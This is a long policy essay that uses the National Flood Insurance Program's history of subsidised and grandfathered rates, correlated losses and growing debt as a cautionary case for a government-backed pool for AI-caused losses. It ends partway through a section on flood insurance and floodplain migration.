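# The National Flood Insurance Program's Underpricing and Debt as a Warning for a Public Pool for AI Losses

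## How insurance prices and public loss pools work

The National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP) is the US government's flood insurer. It has charged many property owners premiums below the cost of their risk, and it owes the Treasury $22.525 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* (2025). Several researchers and policy groups now want the government to backstop losses from artificial intelligence, and such a program could repeat the NFIP's mistakes.

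### The price of one house

If a house has a 1% chance each year of a flood that does $100,000 of damage, its expected loss, the average yearly cost of the risk, is 1% of $100,000, or $1,000. When several losses are possible, the expected loss is the sum of each loss multiplied by its yearly probability. If the same house also had a 4% chance each year of a $10,000 flood, its expected loss would be $1,400.

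The house costs its insurer nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $100,000 in the other one. The cost averages $1,000 a year per house only over a very long time or a great many houses.

Now suppose the insurer charges $400. The other $600 doesn't go away. Other policyholders pay it, or shareholders do, or taxpayers do, and across a million such houses it comes to $600 million a year. The flood program has had a gap of just this kind. For the policies in effect in August 2016, the Congressional Budget Office's *The National Flood Insurance Program* put premiums $1.4 billion below the program's expected costs, mainly because of shortfalls in coastal counties. (The office, CBO for short, is Congress's nonpartisan budget analyst.)

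Even $1,000 is too little, because the insurer also has to pay for selling the policy and inspecting the damage. Arranging access to enough money for a very bad year is expensive too. A full-risk premium covers the expected loss, the running costs and the cost of having money available for those rare years. In a private company, much of that last cost is the return that shareholders demand. The Congressional Budget Office's *How CBO Analyzes Public-Private Risk Sharing in Insurance Markets* (2022) explains that shareholders put up capital only for an expected profit that matches the riskiness of the cover. A public insurer has no shareholders demanding a return, so it can easily leave this part out of its price.

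### Why averaging fails for floods

Insurance depends on averaging. If a million of these houses stand in places that flood independently of one another, about 10,000 of them flood each year and the bill is about $1 billion. The number of flooded houses will typically differ from 10,000 by only a hundred or so, which changes the bill by about 1%, and an insurer can absorb that. Car insurance works in roughly this way, because one driver's crash has very little bearing on whether another driver will crash the same week.

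If all million houses were instead on one river, and any flood reached every one of them, each house would still have a 1% yearly chance of flooding and an expected loss of $1,000. The total would still average $1 billion a year, but the bill would be zero in 99 years out of 100 and $100 billion in the other. Losses that strike many policyholders at once because they share a cause are called correlated losses.

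A pool that charges each house $1,000 a year, exactly the expected loss, and saves all of it needs a century to build up the $100 billion, ignoring interest. The chance that the flood arrives sooner is about 63%. If it arrives in year ten, the pool has $10 billion and must borrow $90 billion. At 3% interest the loan costs $2.7 billion a year, while premiums bring in $1 billion, so the debt grows every year and the pool cannot repay it.

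The pool that charged $400 does worse, because it has to borrow $96 billion and has $400 million a year to service the debt. More troubling, the pool looks financially sound before the loss. For nine years it has collected $400 million a year and paid no claims. Anyone who wants to raise its price to $1,000 has to explain why a program with a surplus should charge two and a half times as much.

Real flood losses are partly correlated. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes a simulation that two researchers based on flood claims in Broward County, Florida. With 100 independent policies, an insurer had to charge 1.51 times the average loss to stay solvent with 99% probability. With 200, it had to charge 1.34 times the average loss. The researchers then added a correlation of 0.04, the small correlation found in US flood claims at county level. The multiples rose to 2.17 for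 100 policies and 2.10 for 200, so doubling the pool barely lowered the price the insurer had to charge.

The problem gets worse when extreme losses tend to coincide, which statisticians call tail dependence. The multiple was then 3.7 for both 100 and 200 policies. When the researchers also assumed a "fat tail", meaning that enormous losses stay fairly likely, the pool became more dangerous as it grew, and the multiple rose from a little over 4 for 100 policies to 8.69 for 200.

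These multiples overstate what a real insurer would charge, because they assume that one year's premiums must cover the losses of a one-in-a-hundred year with no other money available. There is also some market evidence against the most pessimistic view. Private companies sell flood reinsurance to the NFIP, and Cato infers that they don't believe that view, though it concedes they could be wrong.

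A catastrophe insurer therefore needs money beyond this year's premiums, which can come from reserves, reinsurance or loans. Reserves are savings from quiet years, and they build slowly, as the river example shows. Reinsurance is insurance for insurers. A reinsurer takes a premium and pays when claims pass an agreed threshold. Because reinsurers operate globally, they can balance a Florida flood against unrelated risks elsewhere, but they charge for this, which is why the Congressional Budget Office counts the flood program's reinsurance as a net expected cost to the federal budget. Governments can borrow on a scale that no insurer can match, which helps when claims come due before enough premiums have been collected, but borrowing doesn't correct premiums that were too low to begin with.

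AI losses may arrive together, like flood losses along a river, rather than separately, like losses at scattered houses. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the same few general-purpose models now sit inside hiring, lending and health-care software at thousands of unrelated companies. A defect in one model could produce claims at all of them at once, and the insurer's pool would be "one large insured rather than a thousand small ones". CSIS infers this from how the AI industry is built, and the precedent it offers, the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, involved conventional software.

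### How cover changes behaviour

So far the houses have just stood there. Their owners, though, respond to insurance, and to its price.

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care, or more risk, when someone else bears the loss. For example, an owner with full flood cover might put a new furnace back in the basement. Insurers try to limit moral hazard with deductibles, with copayments that leave the customer a share of the loss, and with discounts for precautions. The Cato Institute argues that it largely disappears when the insurer can see how high a house stands and charges accordingly, because the owner then has a good reason to raise the house. Moral hazard remains a problem when the insurer can't observe a precaution, or observes it but doesn't price it. Federal programs are prone to both failures. The Congressional Budget Office says that they rely much less than private insurers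 on risk-based prices, partly to keep cover affordable and partly because they lack data. The lack of data is acute for AI, because insurers generally cannot see which models a customer runs or whether the safety controls it describes exist.

Adverse selection is the tendency of the people at highest risk to be the most eager to buy insurance. Suppose an insurer expects to pay $1,000 a year in claims on a riverside house and $100 on a hilltop house, but charges each owner $550. The hilltop owner drops out, and the insurer is left collecting $550 for a $1,000 risk. It can raise the price, but in a larger pool that drives away the next-safest customers. Charging each house for its own risk solves the problem, and requiring everyone to buy insurance is a cruder solution.

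If the hilltop owner stays and pays the $550, the result is a cross-subsidy, in which some policyholders pay more than their risk costs so that others can pay less. The NFIP has used several cross-subsidies. One is the grandfathered rate, which let an owner keep a premium based on an old flood map after a new map showed higher risk, while other policyholders made up the difference. Cross-subsidies last only as long as the people paying them have no cheaper alternative. Cato compares them to AT&T's old pricing, which charged far more than cost for long-distance calls to keep local calls cheap. When MCI began selling long-distance calls, the overcharged customers left and the arrangement collapsed. A public pool that competes with private insurers has the same weakness, because those insurers will compete for low-risk customers like the hilltop owner.

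Charity hazard is moral hazard that comes from expecting government aid after a disaster. For example, an owner might skip flood insurance because they expect a federal grant to pay for rebuilding the house. Economists had long thought this plausible but had trouble finding evidence of it, and some early studies found more insurance where people received or expected more aid. The effect is hard to measure partly because people who take federal disaster aid must often buy flood insurance afterwards. To avoid this problem, Landry, Turner and Petrolia (2021), in *Flood Insurance Market Penetration and Expectations of Disaster Assistance*, dropped every household that might already have received aid, which left 548 near the Gulf Coast. They also used local aid history and political representation to separate the effect of expecting aid from other reasons people buy insurance. They found that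 owners who thought they would qualify for home-repair grants were 25 to 42% less likely to hold a flood policy.

This effect is large, but it comes from a small regional survey taken in 2010. The same study estimates that charity hazard could account for 817,000 uninsured homes across the United States, a figure that deserves more caution than the Gulf Coast finding.

Like the homeowner without a policy, a company that expects the government to rescue it after a disaster has less reason to spend money on avoiding one, because its losses are capped. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, applies this idea to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

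### Why governments pay anyway

Governments tend to fail when they try to reduce charity hazard by announcing that they won't pay for disaster losses. The economist James Buchanan explained why and called the problem the Samaritan's dilemma. A firm refusal is useful before a disaster because it pushes people to insure and to build carefully. After the disaster, it is too late for the victims to take more care, and their losses are on the evening news, so the government pays. People expect this, so they don't believe the original refusal.

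Congress passed at least 128 disaster relief acts between 1803 and 1947, according to the Cato Institute, so a homeowner had reason to expect help after a disaster. Governments do sometimes refuse relief, as President Grover Cleveland did in 1887 when he vetoed aid for Texas farmers after a drought.

After the SARS outbreak of 2003, most insurers excluded pandemics from the policies that cover a business's lost income. When governments ordered shutdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020, those businesses had no cover, and Congress created the Paycheck Protection Program, for which no one had paid premiums. The program made more than 11 million loans worth about $800 billion, most of which the Congressional Budget Office expected the government to forgive.

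The best argument for public insurance is that if the government is going to pay for losses regardless, it should collect premiums first and set some conditions. But this argument holds only if the premium is close to the full-risk level. If the government charges $400 for a house whose full-risk premium is $1,000, the owner pays part of the cost and the government has promised in writing, in advance, to pay the rest.

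### Selling, reinsuring, indemnifying

Governments that take on catastrophic losses do so in three main ways, and they differ in whose money goes first.

The NFIP insures property owners directly. Private companies handle most of the sales and claims, but the government sets the terms and premiums and takes on all the risk, then passes some of it to reinsurers. No private insurer's capital absorbs losses before the program's own funds do, so the program is directly exposed to mistakes in its premiums.

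The US government acts as a reinsurer for terrorism insurance. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, private insurers must offer terrorism cover to their commercial customers, and the Treasury shares the extreme losses. As the Congressional Budget Office described the terms in 2022, each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant lines, plus 20% of losses above that. The government pays the rest until total losses reach $100 billion. This arrangement is a backstop, a government promise to pay losses above what private insurers or an industry can bear.

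The Treasury charges nothing in advance for this promise. It is supposed to recover most of its money later through a post-event assessment, a surcharge on commercial insurance policies, including those of businesses with no terrorism cover. In CBO's example of a localised attack with $50.4 billion of insured losses, insurers would pay $19.2 billion and the Treasury $31.2 billion, of which it would have to recoup $23.5 billion. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, approve of the design because it avoids improvised bailouts and leaves insurers with a stake in pricing the risk correctly. CBO is less sure about the recoupment, because no attack had ever triggered it and policymakers might hesitate to impose the surcharge on time after a very large attack, particularly in a weak economy.

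Nuclear power is the main American case of indemnifying an industry, which means promising to pay what its companies would otherwise owe to the people they harm. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 divides the coverage into layers. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear companies collectively cover about $13 billion more, and the government is the backstop for losses beyond that. The act also caps the industry's total liability. The government has earned a little money from the arrangement, but no American reactor accident has come near the top layer, so those earnings are weak evidence that the fees were high enough.

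A public AI loss pool is any government-run or government-backed fund for large losses caused by AI. It could sell policies directly, for example to a hospital whose own insurer has excluded AI from its cover. It could also reinsure the private companies that still offer such cover, or indemnify frontier developers. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes indemnifying developers and charging them compulsory fees that rise with each developer's estimated risk. As a reinsurer or indemnifier, the government would cover only losses above the amount covered by private money. This would protect it from small and medium losses but leave it with the rarest and largest ones, whose expected cost is the hardest to estimate.

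## The original design and its low prices, 1968 to 2004

### Why private insurers left

Private companies sold flood insurance in the United States before 1929, with poor results. One insurer began offering it along the Mississippi and Missouri Rivers in 1897, after serious floods there in the previous two years, and two floods in 1899 bankrupted the company. Thirty fire insurers tried again in the 1920s, and insurance magazines praised them for putting the business on a sound basis. The Mississippi flood of 1927 and more flooding in 1928 caused enormous losses. Every responsible company had withdrawn by the end of 1928, according to a history by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues quoted in the Cato Institute's *Solving Congress's Samaritan's Dilemma*.

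These companies had faced correlated losses and adverse selection at the same time, as Pew Charitable Trusts' *How 20th-Century Events Shaped the National Flood Insurance Program* (2016) explains. Insurers gave much the same reasons a generation later. In Time's 1950s article *Flood Insurance*, an executive warned that one flood could bankrupt every insurance company.

Congress tried to fill the gap with the Federal Flood Insurance Act of 1956, which authorised federal insurance, reinsurance and loans for flood losses. But Congress then refused to fund the insurance, and the new agency closed without ever having a workable program.

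### Hurricane Betsy and two reports

Senator Harrison Williams of New Jersey introduced bills for a new study of flood insurance in 1962, 1963 and 1965. The Senate passed them, but none became law. Hurricane Betsy struck Florida and Louisiana in September 1965 and flooded large parts of New Orleans. Two months later, Congress ordered the study in the relief act for the storm's victims and assigned it to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD).

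Congress received two reports on flood policy within days of each other in August 1966. HUD's *Insurance and Other Programs for Financial Assistance to Flood Victims* (1966), which Congress had ordered, concluded that national flood insurance was feasible. The other report came from a task force led by the geographer Gilbert White, which the Johnson administration had asked to review flood policy as a whole.

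The Task Force on Federal Flood Control Policy's *A Unified National Program for Managing Flood Losses* (1966) supported flood insurance in principle. If the owner of every new building paid a yearly charge in proportion to its hazard, people would build on a floodplain only when the advantages outweighed the full cost, and they would take any precaution that cost less than the damage it prevented. But the task force warned that a misapplied program "could aggravate rather than ameliorate the flood problem", because insuring new buildings for less than their risk warranted would encourage people to build where they shouldn't. It singled out the "postage stamp" premium, a flat rate for bottomland and upland alike, as a windfall for owners of flood-prone land.

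The task force also wanted studies of average damages and how much they varied, followed by a limited trial in different kinds of places, with different rates for old and new buildings, and then an evaluation. It wanted no one to propose a national program to Congress until these steps were finished. It said an incomplete study would raise false hopes and invite hasty decisions.

HUD moved faster and, with help from other agencies, drafted a bill to carry out its own report (Resources for the Future, *Flood Insurance*). President Lyndon Johnson championed the idea (Knowles and Kunreuther, *Troubled Waters*, 2014), and Congress passed the National Flood Insurance Act in 1968.

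White later said, in an interview for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Water Resources People and Issues*, that a small regional program with full-risk rates for new occupants would have avoided most of the trouble that followed. He was judging his own advice and probably overstated its benefits. A trial of a few years could have shown how many people would buy policies and how hard the mapping was, but it could hardly have shown how long old houses would last or what a rare storm would cost.

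### The bargain

HUD's study had found that about 2% of the country's homes would suffer more than half of the average yearly flood damage. In places that flooded at least once every five years, typical yearly damage was $3.60 per $100 of house and contents, so a family with $20,000 of property would have owed $720 a year for insurance, before running costs. In the safest mapped zone, the figure was 4 cents per $100, or $8 a year for the same family.

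HUD reasoned that people already living in the areas most at risk of flooding couldn't afford the full price and had put their money into their homes before anyone told them the risk, while people who had not yet built could go elsewhere. HUD therefore proposed a discount only for existing buildings, as an interim measure while land use adjusted. The 1968 Act followed this plan. The American Academy of Actuaries describes the result as two basic types of premium, full-risk and subsidised.

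Residents could buy federal flood insurance only if their town or county joined the program and adopted its building rules. A community had to require permits for building in the mapped high-risk zone, where the chance of flooding is at least 1% a year. It also had to require the lowest floor of any new home there to be at or above the base flood elevation, the height that floodwater has a 1% chance of reaching in a given year. Local officials were responsible for enforcing the rules. Reviews for the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which took over the program in 1979, found that only 58 to 70% of buildings fully complied, the Congressional Research Service reports.

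Congress gave the discount to more buildings than HUD had planned, which mattered later. HUD had wanted to deny it to anything built after flood insurance became available. The rule Congress settled on covers any building built before the end of 1974 or before its community's first flood insurance rate map, whichever is later. In a town that got its first map in 1985, a house finished in 1984 could get the subsidised rate.

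HUD had also recommended that the federal government pay the difference between the discounted premium and the full one. Congress authorised the discount but never provided yearly appropriations to cover it, according to Congress's audit office (GAO, 1994). Those appropriations would have made the subsidy appear in every federal budget. Instead, the program held less money than it needed, and Congress did not have to vote on the shortfall until a flood came.

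Buying a policy was voluntary until the Flood Disaster Protection Act of 1973. Since then, federally regulated lenders have had to require flood insurance on mortgaged buildings in the high-risk zones of participating communities. HUD's 1966 survey had suggested that most people in flood-prone areas would accept such a condition. Owners without a mortgage could still go uninsured, and lenders didn't always enforce the rule. In 2006 a RAND study for FEMA estimated that only about half of the single-family homes in high-risk zones had flood insurance.

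The requirement to buy flood insurance applied only in the high-risk zones, so it made the pool larger without making it much safer. It also brought in many older buildings at the subsidised rate. GAO's *Flood Insurance* (2008) points out that the program's policies were concentrated in the riskiest places because the owners at greatest risk had to buy and the program had to accept almost every applicant.

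### The subsidised rate

About 77% of residential policies carried the subsidised rate in 1978, 39% in 1985 and 24% in 2004, according to GAO's second report titled *Flood Insurance* (2008), published a month after the first. The number of subsidised policies rose over the same period, from about 740,000 to 1.05 million. Their share fell only because the rest of the program grew faster.

Subsidised policyholders paid on average 35 to 40% of the full-risk rate. The program's staff calculated that in fiscal 1991 these policyholders paid $780 million less than they would have at full-risk rates, assuming none would have dropped their coverage. That shortfall was more than the roughly $660 million a year the whole program was collecting in premiums by early 1994.

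In 1994 the average subsidised premium was about $401, higher than the average full-risk premium of about $247, because the subsidised policies covered older buildings, which usually stood lower. These buildings were four and a half times as likely to flood as buildings that met the program's standards, and each flood did about a third more damage, so their losses were about six times as high. Removing the discount would have raised the average subsidised premium to about $1,100. But owners who already paid more than their neighbours in newer houses would not have felt subsidised, and would have been hard to persuade that their premiums should nearly triple.

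The law contained no formula for the discount. Administrators at first charged what they thought people could afford, and they cut subsidised rates during the 1970s to attract more buyers. They raised these rates sharply in the early 1980s, and the number of subsidised policies fell from 1.09 million in 1980 to about 705,000 in 1985. GAO estimated in the early 1980s that doubling all premiums would lead about 40% of policyholders to cancel.

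The best argument for the discount is that owners who would cancel their policies without it may turn to federal grants and cheap loans after a flood. In 1994 GAO could not tell whether ending the subsidy would save the government money overall, and a discounted premium may well be better than none. But this is a reason to pay for the discount openly, as HUD had proposed, rather than to run an insurer that is permanently short of income.

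Congress expected fewer buildings to receive the discount over time, as owners tore down old ones and replaced them with new ones insured at full price. Owners demolished far fewer than expected, and some renovated instead and kept the discount. The discount also stayed with the building, so each new buyer could get it, even if the house had gone uninsured for years. Between 1986 and 2004, claims on subsidised policies exceeded their premiums by $962 million.

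### The grandfathered rate

When a new flood map moved a house into a riskier zone, FEMA often let the owner keep the old rate. Owners whose buildings had complied with the map in force when they were built could qualify by documenting the zone and flood elevation on that map. Owners whose buildings were older than the maps, or had not complied with the rules when built, could generally qualify if they had kept flood insurance continuously and had not altered the building in certain ways. The old rate had no end date and passed to the buyer when the house was sold.

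Grandfathering had a similar effect to the subsidised rate, but it was FEMA's own policy, whereas Congress had ordered the discount for old buildings. FEMA thought it unfair to charge people more for a hazard they couldn't have known about when they followed the rules. It also worried that steep increases would make owners drop their insurance and communities fight new maps. These are sensible concerns, but FEMA's officials conceded that the practice hid the true risk from owners and so gave them less reason to protect their houses.

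FEMA did not call the grandfathered rate a subsidy, because the owner still paid the average price for the old zone, but its officials acknowledged to GAO that it created a cross-subsidy. Keeping riskier houses in the old zone raises that zone's average. Suppose 90 houses in a low-risk zone have an expected loss of $300 each, and ten more, which a new map puts at $1,000 each, keep their low-risk rating. The average for all 100 is $370. If everyone pays that, the 90 safer owners each pay $70 too much to cover the $630 that each of the other ten underpays.

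A cross-subsidy covers its cost only if the insurer knows how much extra to charge other policyholders. FEMA had never counted its grandfathered properties, and in 2008 it did not know where they were or how much they cost the program. GAO concluded that other policyholders were paying for part of the shortfall and taxpayers for the rest. FEMA continued grandfathering until its 2021 pricing system began to phase it out.

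### Broad zones and old maps

By the 2000s, about three-quarters of policyholders officially paid full-risk rates, but those rates were rough. FEMA classed buildings by flood zone, type of occupancy and elevation, a system that had not fundamentally changed since the 1970s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Flood Insurance Program* (2021). It charged each class the same rate nationwide. A house on a wide, shallow floodplain and a house in a steep mountain valley could pay the same price per $100 of cover, though a flood would damage them very differently.

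In 1966, HUD advised that each flood-prone area should have its own premiums. It had found that cities with equally frequent floods could have quite different damage, because the water rose higher in some than in others. The program began with separate rates for each community, but dropped them when thousands of communities had joined and the system became unwieldy, and FEMA judged that the differences between communities were too small to justify the work.

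GAO tested that judgment by comparing premiums and claims in each state from 1978 to 2007. Claims exceeded premiums in 11 of the 30 years in Missouri and West Virginia, and in none of those years in Colorado, New Mexico and Alaska. The comparison is suggestive at best, since 30 years is a short period for judging flood risk and GAO could not separate subsidised policies from full-risk ones.

The underlying data were also old. In April 2008, half of the program's roughly 105,700 flood maps were at least 15 years old. FEMA's estimates of how often floods would reach a given height came from the 1970s, with some corrections from the early 1980s. Developers had since paved over land that used to absorb rain, which makes floods higher and pushes them past the lines on the map. Many communities still assumed that everything outside the high-risk zone was safe.

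FEMA could have learned from its claims, but adjusters had filled in the records poorly. Between 1998 and 2004, 44 to 49% of paid claims listed a water depth of zero. FEMA thought the errors would have little effect on premiums. GAO was not convinced, because FEMA had not checked how recording damage from deeper floods as zero-depth damage affected its estimates for those deeper floods.

### Houses that flooded again and again

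Repetitive loss properties accounted for about 1% of the program's policies and about 30% of the claims dollars it had paid. Most of these properties were insured at the subsidised rate.

That comparison slightly exaggerates the problem. The category includes only houses that have flooded more than once, so its record is bound to look bad, and some of the houses were merely unlucky. But luck is unlikely to explain 30 times their share of policies. A private insurer would have raised the price or refused to renew, but the flood program had to accept nearly all applicants, and the law limited how fast it could raise its rates. An owner could rebuild in the same spot, at the same height, and insure the house again at a discount.

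The main exception was for substantially damaged buildings. If repairs would cost at least half of a building's market value, the owner had to bring it up to the standards for new construction. Below that level, raising or moving the building was voluntary. HUD had proposed in 1966 that the government buy out heavily damaged properties and stop giving relief repeatedly in the same place. Congress did not create grants specifically for repeatedly flooded properties until 2004, when it also ordered higher premiums for owners who refused help to reduce their risk. The largest of the new grant programs spent none of its fiscal 2006 and 2007 money during those two years.

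### The historical average loss year

In 1981, after discussions with Congress, the program's administrators set a target for its overall income, called the historical average loss year. The target was the average of the program's yearly losses since 1978, adjusted for inflation and the number of policies. Each year the administrators estimated how much the full-risk policies would bring in, subtracted that from the target, and set the subsidised rates to raise the rest.

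Setting an objective target was better than guessing what owners could afford. FEMA said the target helped it resist outside pressure for low rates, and the rate increases that followed reduced the program's losses. But the target was flawed because no catastrophe had happened since 1978. In 1994 GAO reported that the program's long-run expected loss was about twice its historical average. Subsidised policyholders were paying 92% of what their policies cost based on the historical average, but only 33% based on the long-run expected loss.

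HUD had anticipated this in its 1966 study, which called pricing from past losses "inapplicable for floods" because losses vary so much that even an average over many years can be far from the true average. The study also warned that a fund with correct premiums could lose money for as long as 20 years.

A simple case shows how the error arises. Suppose a flood program loses $1 billion in an ordinary year and $20 billion in a catastrophic one, and each year has a 1-in-50 chance of being catastrophic. The true average annual loss is $0.98 billion (98% of $1 billion) plus $0.40 billion (2% of $20 billion), or $1.38 billion.

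The program's managers don't know these odds, so they take the average of their 30 years of records. The chance of no catastrophe in a given year is 0.98, so the chance of none in all 30 years is 0.98^30, or about 55%.

| Catastrophic years in the 30-year record | Chance | Average loss in the record | Error against $1.38 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | $1 billion | 28% too low |
| One | 33% | $1.63 billion | 18% too high |
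| Two or more | 12% | $2.27 billion or more | at least 64% too high |

The managers never set the right price, and more often than not they charge too little. The annual shortfall of $380 million adds up to $19 billion over 50 years, which equals the difference in losses between a catastrophic year and an ordinary one. They can't easily wait for better data, because they would need 149 years of records to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one catastrophe.

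FEMA did add a margin. In most years from 2001 to 2006 it aimed to collect about 15 to 25% more than the historical average. In the example above, the managers would need to add 38%.

Louisiana is a real case of the same error. From 1978 to 2004, its policyholders paid $428 million more in premiums than they received in claims, in 2007 dollars. Anyone who set Louisiana's premiums from those 27 years would have thought the state profitable. Including the next three years, with the hurricanes of 2005, turns the surplus into a deficit of $11.8 billion.

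An average of past losses gives catastrophes no weight until one happens. The average then rises, but federal law at the time capped rate increases at an average of 10% a year for each class of property. In the example, one catastrophic year raises the target from $1 billion to $1.63 billion, so premiums would have needed six yearly increases to catch up. FEMA faced this problem after 2005. Adjusted for later prices and policy numbers, that year's losses came to an estimated $23.2 billion. FEMA counted only $2.1 billion of them, about a tenth, in its average, because the full amount would have required increases far above the cap.

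### Why few people worried

Until 2005 the program's debts were small, and it always cleared them. It owed $917 million in fiscal 1980, the first year in the year-by-year figures in the Congressional Research Service's *National Flood Insurance Program Borrowing Authority* (2026). Between 1980 and 1985, Congress appropriated about $1.2 billion, by GAO's count, to repay what the program had borrowed. Flood losses were fairly low for much of the 1980s, and the program owed nothing from the end of fiscal 1985 until 1993.

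Claims in fiscal 1993 reached about $984 million, more than double the historical average, after a winter storm in the Northeast, a March flood in Florida and the great Midwest flood that summer. The program borrowed $100 million that December and more over the next few years. Its debt peaked at $917 million in fiscal 1997, almost exactly the 1980 figure, and the program repaid all of it by the end of fiscal 2003.

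The program ran deficits in about half of the years from 1978 to 2004 and lost $2 billion over the whole period, even though flooding was historically low. Taxpayers also helped with its earlier debt. To a member of Congress in 2004 the program would still have seemed to be using its borrowing authority as intended, borrowing in bad years and repaying in good ones, because that impression didn't account for the mild weather or the taxpayers' help.

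GAO had said in 1994 that claims and expenses were bound to exceed the program's funds in some years, and that the $1 billion the program could then borrow would not cover a catastrophe. Program officials told GAO that a year with $3 billion to $4 billion of claims had a 1-in-1,000 chance of occurring. At those odds, a $4 billion loss adds only $4 million a year to the expected loss. That is hard to reconcile with a long-run expected loss of twice the historical average, which was then about $450 million a year. Large losses would have had to add roughly another $450 million a year, which would require them to be much more common or much larger than the officials believed.

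Congress raised the borrowing limit to $1.5 billion in 1996. At the end of fiscal 2004 the program had about 4.3 million residential policies and no debt.

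## Whether cheap flood insurance encouraged building in floodplains

Population growth figures can't settle whether the flood program put more homes in the path of floods, because they don't show what people would have done without federal insurance. Critics often accuse the program of this, and the R Street Institute (2020), a free-market think tank, calls it "a primary facilitator of building in flood-prone areas". R Street points out that the population of coastal counties grew by 50.9 million, or 45%, between 1970 and 2010, and credits part of this growth to the new flood cover. Census counts show the whole US population growing by about 52% over the same 40 years, so the coastal counties grew more slowly than the country, though they might have grown even more slowly without the program.

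The accusation also combines four different effects. Cheap insurance could lead developers to build more houses on floodplains, draw more people to live there, help owners rebuild in the same spot after a flood, or make owners less careful about protecting their existing houses. An old house that floods five times costs the program money even if nobody builds anything new nearby.

### Why the answer isn't obvious

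Congress had tried to keep cheap flood insurance from encouraging floodplain construction. It denied the official discount to new buildings in mapped high-risk zones and required builders to elevate them, which made construction more expensive.

Insurance can attract people to a floodplain even when premiums cover expected losses. Most owners of a riverside house with an expected loss of $1,000 would pay more than that to avoid the risk, so being able to insure it for $1,000 makes the house more attractive. Peralta and Scott (2023) set out this argument formally in *Does the National Flood Insurance Program Drive Migration to Higher Risk Areas?* and conclude that the benefit is larger in riskier places. People who choose to live by the river for this reason pay the expected cost of their choice, so their decision is not obviously a problem.

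A discount is different because other people pay part of the cost. If the owner's premium is a fraction θ of the expected loss r, other people pay the remaining (1 − θ)r. When θ is 0.4, they pay $600 a year towards the riverside house, but only $60 towards a house with an expected loss of $100. The discount is therefore worth more to owners of houses with higher expected flood losses.

Ideally, a study would separate the effect of being able to buy flood insurance at all from the effect of the discount, but this is very hard. Private flood cover was mostly unavailable before the program, so researchers can't observe how the same towns would have grown with full-price insurance.

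The incentives also varied with the age and location of the building:

| Building | Price of cover | Elevation rule | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| House older than its community's first rate map | Subsidised | Only after major damage or renovation | Owner stays, with less reason to raise the house |
| New house in a member community with no rate map yet | Subsidised | Usually none | More building |
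| New house in a mapped high-risk zone | Officially full-risk | Lowest floor at or above the base flood elevation | Unclear |
| New house just outside the zone | Low, whatever its own risk | None | More building |

Towns could join an "emergency" phase of the program with only a rough map and low coverage limits. FEMA often took years, sometimes decades, to draw the detailed rate map a town needed for full membership.

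### New building

In 1982, GAO found no relationship between the availability of flood insurance and the pace of development. It did not attempt a rigorous statistical test, because it thought one was unlikely to give a precise answer. It also surveyed 115 people familiar with coastal development, and 98 of them thought flood insurance encouraged it. GAO concluded that the program gave "a marginal added incentive" to build on the coast. The survey is weak support for this, since the respondents had no better way than GAO of knowing what would have happened without the program.

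In 1998, the economists Joseph Cordes and Anthony Yezer found a much larger effect in 42 beachfront communities across seven states. They found that joining the emergency phase raised permits for single-family houses by around 50%, and that moving to full membership had no additional effect. This fits the incentives in the table, because new houses in the emergency phase could get subsidised cover without meeting a set flood elevation. But towns had some choice about when to enter the emergency phase. If towns that expected a building boom joined early, the estimate would include growth that would have happened without the program.

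In *Does National Flood Insurance Program Participation Induce Housing Development?*, Browne, Dehring and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid this problem by studying Florida from 1975 to 1989, when almost all of its communities joined the program. The program's mapping schedule largely determined when each community joined, and the researchers argue that the schedule depended on flood risk, not on how fast a place was growing. They compared housing permits and construction starts across counties as more of each county's communities joined.

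After communities joined the program, construction rose in inland counties but fell significantly in coastal counties with an average amount of flood-zone land. If R Street's account were right, we would expect nearly the opposite, since flooding is worst on the coast and a discount would be worth most there.

An earlier working paper with the same title, by Dehring, Lastrapes and colleagues (2014), covers a longer period, and its results differ somewhat. It estimates that permits rose by 24 to 30% in an average Florida county whose communities all joined. The rise was 56 to almost 70% in inland counties, while the researchers detected no change in coastal counties. The population of inland counties grew by only about 1%, so new residents do not account for most of the new houses. The researchers suggest that developers were speculating or that people from other states were buying second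 homes.

They also checked whether fast-growing places had joined first, by comparing the order of joining with each county's income growth in the previous year. The correlation was about −0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. This suggests that fast-growing places had not joined first, but income growth is only a rough stand-in for a coming housing boom.

In the working paper's model, joining the program added about 67 single-family permits a year in an inland community with no floodplain, and 17 more than that in one where floodplain made up 10% of the developable land. About four-fifths of the estimated increase in the second community was therefore unrelated to the amount of floodplain. A town with no floodplain has little use for flood insurance, so something else that changed at about the same time may explain part of the increase. However, people do buy flood insurance outside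 mapped zones, and the researchers had to measure floodplain land from recent maps, which may obscure the relationship between floodplain and permits.

The county data also don't record whether a new inland house stood beside a river or on a hill, so a 60% rise in a county's permits doesn't mean that floodplain building rose 60%.

To explain the coastal result, co-author David Eckles says in *Perilous property*, Terry College of Business' summary of the research, that he suspects requirements such as building heights made construction there more expensive. The team did not test this. Earlier work by Carolyn Dehring offers some support, finding that land prices fell in the most hazardous coastal zones after communities joined the program. If cheap insurance had been worth more to buyers than the rules cost them, prices should have risen.

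*The National Flood Insurance Program and Housing Development*, a student thesis by Tomlinson that used similar methods, found no effect on housing across Georgia's counties as a whole. The effect was weakly negative inland, where Florida had its boom, and more strongly negative in coastal areas with at least a 1-in-500 yearly chance of flooding. The only finding common to both states is that joining the program didn't set off a coastal building boom.

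### Where people live

Peralta and Scott studied population rather than building permits, and covered the whole country. By 1978 the government had given rough maps to 13,600 of the communities most at risk. FEMA then replaced these with detailed rate maps, at a pace that varied widely between its regional offices. Once a community had its rate map, it had a year to join the flood insurance program fully or lose access to some federal disaster aid, and most joined. Peralta and Scott used federal tax returns from 1990 to 2011 to compare county populations before and after the rate maps arrived.

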